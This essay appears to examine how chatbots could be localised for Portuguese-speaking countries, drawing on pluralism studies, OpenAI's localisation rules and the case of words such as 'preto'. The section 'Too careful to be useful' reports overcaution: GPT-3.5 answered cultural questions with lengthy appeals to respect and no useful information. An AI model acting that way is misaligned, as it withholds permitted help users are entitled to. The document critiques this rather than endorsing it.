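Brazil is the only Portuguese-speaking country where researchers have tested such methods on a large scale, although they measured values in general, not offence. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies, three of which reflected different values. For instance, someone writing about a loss might prefer a reply that draws on their faith or a secular one.

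People within each country disagreed widely. Most were near the middle, but a substantial share in each country preferred traditional replies, and another share preferred secular ones. A chatbot that gave every Brazilian the typical Brazilian answer would therefore suit many Brazilians badly. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less than the people. Nearly all their English replies leaned secular and towards individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Their Portuguese replies leaned the same way, but less strongly.

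This causes a problem for anyone who tries to learn what users want by showing them several replies from a model. When the researchers generated four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. When they told the model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Word choice could vary too little in the same way. If all four drafts of a story call the hero *negro*, a Black Brazilian who prefers *preto* can't show that preference by choosing among them, and the company will record her choice as approval of *negro*.

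The team used the second method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, which don't include Portugal, Angola or Mozambique. For 44% of the comparisons, people also explained their choice, which could help a developer tell whether they disliked a word or the reply's length.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt language models to particular countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a values survey, which had nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They used language models to turn the respondents' answers into about 500,000 examples, each with a request, a reply the respondent would presumably prefer and one they wouldn't. They then trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries, including Brazil.

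Every version moved closer to its country's values on an automatic score, with the error falling by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Human judgments were less favourable in Brazil. Judges compared pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the one more typical of values commonly held in their country.

| Country | Chance of choosing the adapted model over the original | Chance of choosing it over one trained on Zhang and colleagues' data |
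| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 72% | 62% |
| Japan | 71% | not tested |
| Brazil | 58% | 52% |

Neither Brazilian result differs significantly from the 50% expected from guessing, though a company relying on the automatic score would have concluded that the chatbot had improved. About 40 Brazilians took part in each comparison, so a small real improvement could have gone undetected. But the researchers chose the 36 requests on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. If Brazilians could hardly tell the models apart on those, they would probably notice even less difference in ordinary use.

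The team also tried telling the model which country the user was from, but this reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which wasn't significant. In the P3B3 test, asking a Llama model of the same size for European Portuguese raised its score from 12.6 to 47.7. The two scales aren't comparable, but an instruction seems to change a model's dialect much more easily than its values. Agarwal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models built for particular regions tend to be "fluent but foreign", with local grammar and American values.

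The models trained for individual countries resembled one another far more than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between them. A model that matched a country's average more closely could caricature its people. The training examples also reproduce respondents' beliefs, including that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide whether a model should express such views. For offensiveness, a company can avoid some of these problems by teaching the model what people in a country object to, without training it to express their opinions.

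### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) similarly allows a local version of ChatGPT to change the language or tone of a reply, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must say what kind of information is missing and why. In every country, the company also rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and undermining people's participation in civic life.

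Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, neither a user's preferences nor a country's can override any principle above the level of a "guideline", except where the law requires it. This rule covers products that OpenAI offers directly to the public, so an app that another company built on the same model might behave differently. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the main changes as concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, and doesn't mention localisation.

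The rule works well for *preto*. Whether people in Lisbon object to the word is a matter of fact, and a user in São Paulo who asks about Lisbon should get the same facts as a user in Porto. The word the chatbot itself uses for a Black character is closer to a choice of language and can vary.

Political names are harder to classify as tone or substance. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. A similar version for Angolan schools would presumably speak of the struggle for national liberation, while a Portuguese one might say *Guerra Colonial* or *Guerra do Ultramar*. None of these names is neutral, even though each is in the local language. A chatbot can reduce the bias by giving the other side's name the first time it mentions the war. If a ministry asked OpenAI to remove the other side's name, OpenAI would have to decide whether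 that was a change of tone or substance.

OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a sensible worry for a company with users in nearly every country. But if OpenAI won't judge, whoever gives the instructions has more influence, and in a version of the chatbot made for one country, that may be a government.

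eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a planned version for the United Arab Emirates, with a local Arabic dialect and restrictions that follow the country's laws and values. It repeats a report by the news site Semafor in which one person involved gave as a goal that the chatbot should "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". This is one unnamed person's account, and OpenAI reportedly intends to keep offering the standard ChatGPT there too. If the account is right, though, the plan is hard to square with a rule that localisation can't change the balance of facts.

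An Angolan version could raise the same conflict over the 2027 election. If the regulator declared UNITA's complaints of fraud false, ChatGPT might have to leave them out. If it displayed a notice that it had omitted something for legal reasons, users would at least know to look elsewhere. It would also matter whether Angolans could still use the standard version, because they could then compare the two and see what the government wanted hidden.

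### Too careful to be useful

A chatbot that tries to respect every country can end up saying little. Li and colleagues complained that GPT-3.5 answered questions about cultural differences at length, urging everyone to be respectful but giving no useful information. Their adapted models were more direct. When an AI judge compared answers to 65 open-ended questions, the Portuguese version won on 37 more questions than GPT-3.5 did, or 51 to 14 if there were no ties. But they had trained the model to give one culture's typical answer, so it sounded confident about matters on which Brazilians disagree.

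A chatbot can keep its answer brief by starting with advice the user can act on and then saying who would disagree. If a student in Lisbon asks whether she can call her lecturer *preto*, the chatbot could advise against it unless he uses the word himself, because some people in Portugal hear it as an insult even when a Brazilian means it neutrally. If she asks from São Paulo, it could explain that many Black Brazilians use the word for themselves and that a stranger's tone matters. If she asks from Maputo, it should say that it has little evidence about Mozambique and not present the answer for Lisbon as a local one.

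The chatbot can often avoid the problem by suggesting a different wording. The student wants to praise her lecturer, and *aquele professor é o melhor da faculdade* ("that teacher is the best in the faculty") is praise in all three cities. She loses nothing if the chatbot suggests this, but a rule to avoid such words in everything it writes would be harmful, because it would also avoid *preto* when summarising the Brazilian census or helping a Black Brazilian write about her own life.

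Personalisation can handle some of the remaining cases. Users could set their variety of Portuguese separately from how much swearing they accept, since a Brazilian in Lisbon may want Brazilian grammar without swearwords such as *merda*. A lesbian who calls herself *sapatão* could ask the chatbot to use the word for her too. Her setting should apply to how it addresses her, and shouldn't lead it to call other women *sapatão* in messages to them.

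A company could test whether any of this works by borrowing the design of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), a study in English and German. All its participants rated the same replies to questions about gender, so differences in the ratings couldn't come from different material. They used separate scales for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping and other qualities. People in Lisbon, São Paulo, Luanda and Maputo could all rate one set of replies about *preto* on similar scales. A polite but useless reply would then score low for helpfulness, and one that treated all Mozambicans as alike would score high for stereotyping.

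Finding raters would be the hard part. Agarwal and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had to leave out Zimbabwe because too few people there were registered. A company might well have the same trouble in neighboring Mozambique, and would then need to pay someone in Maputo to recruit people in person.
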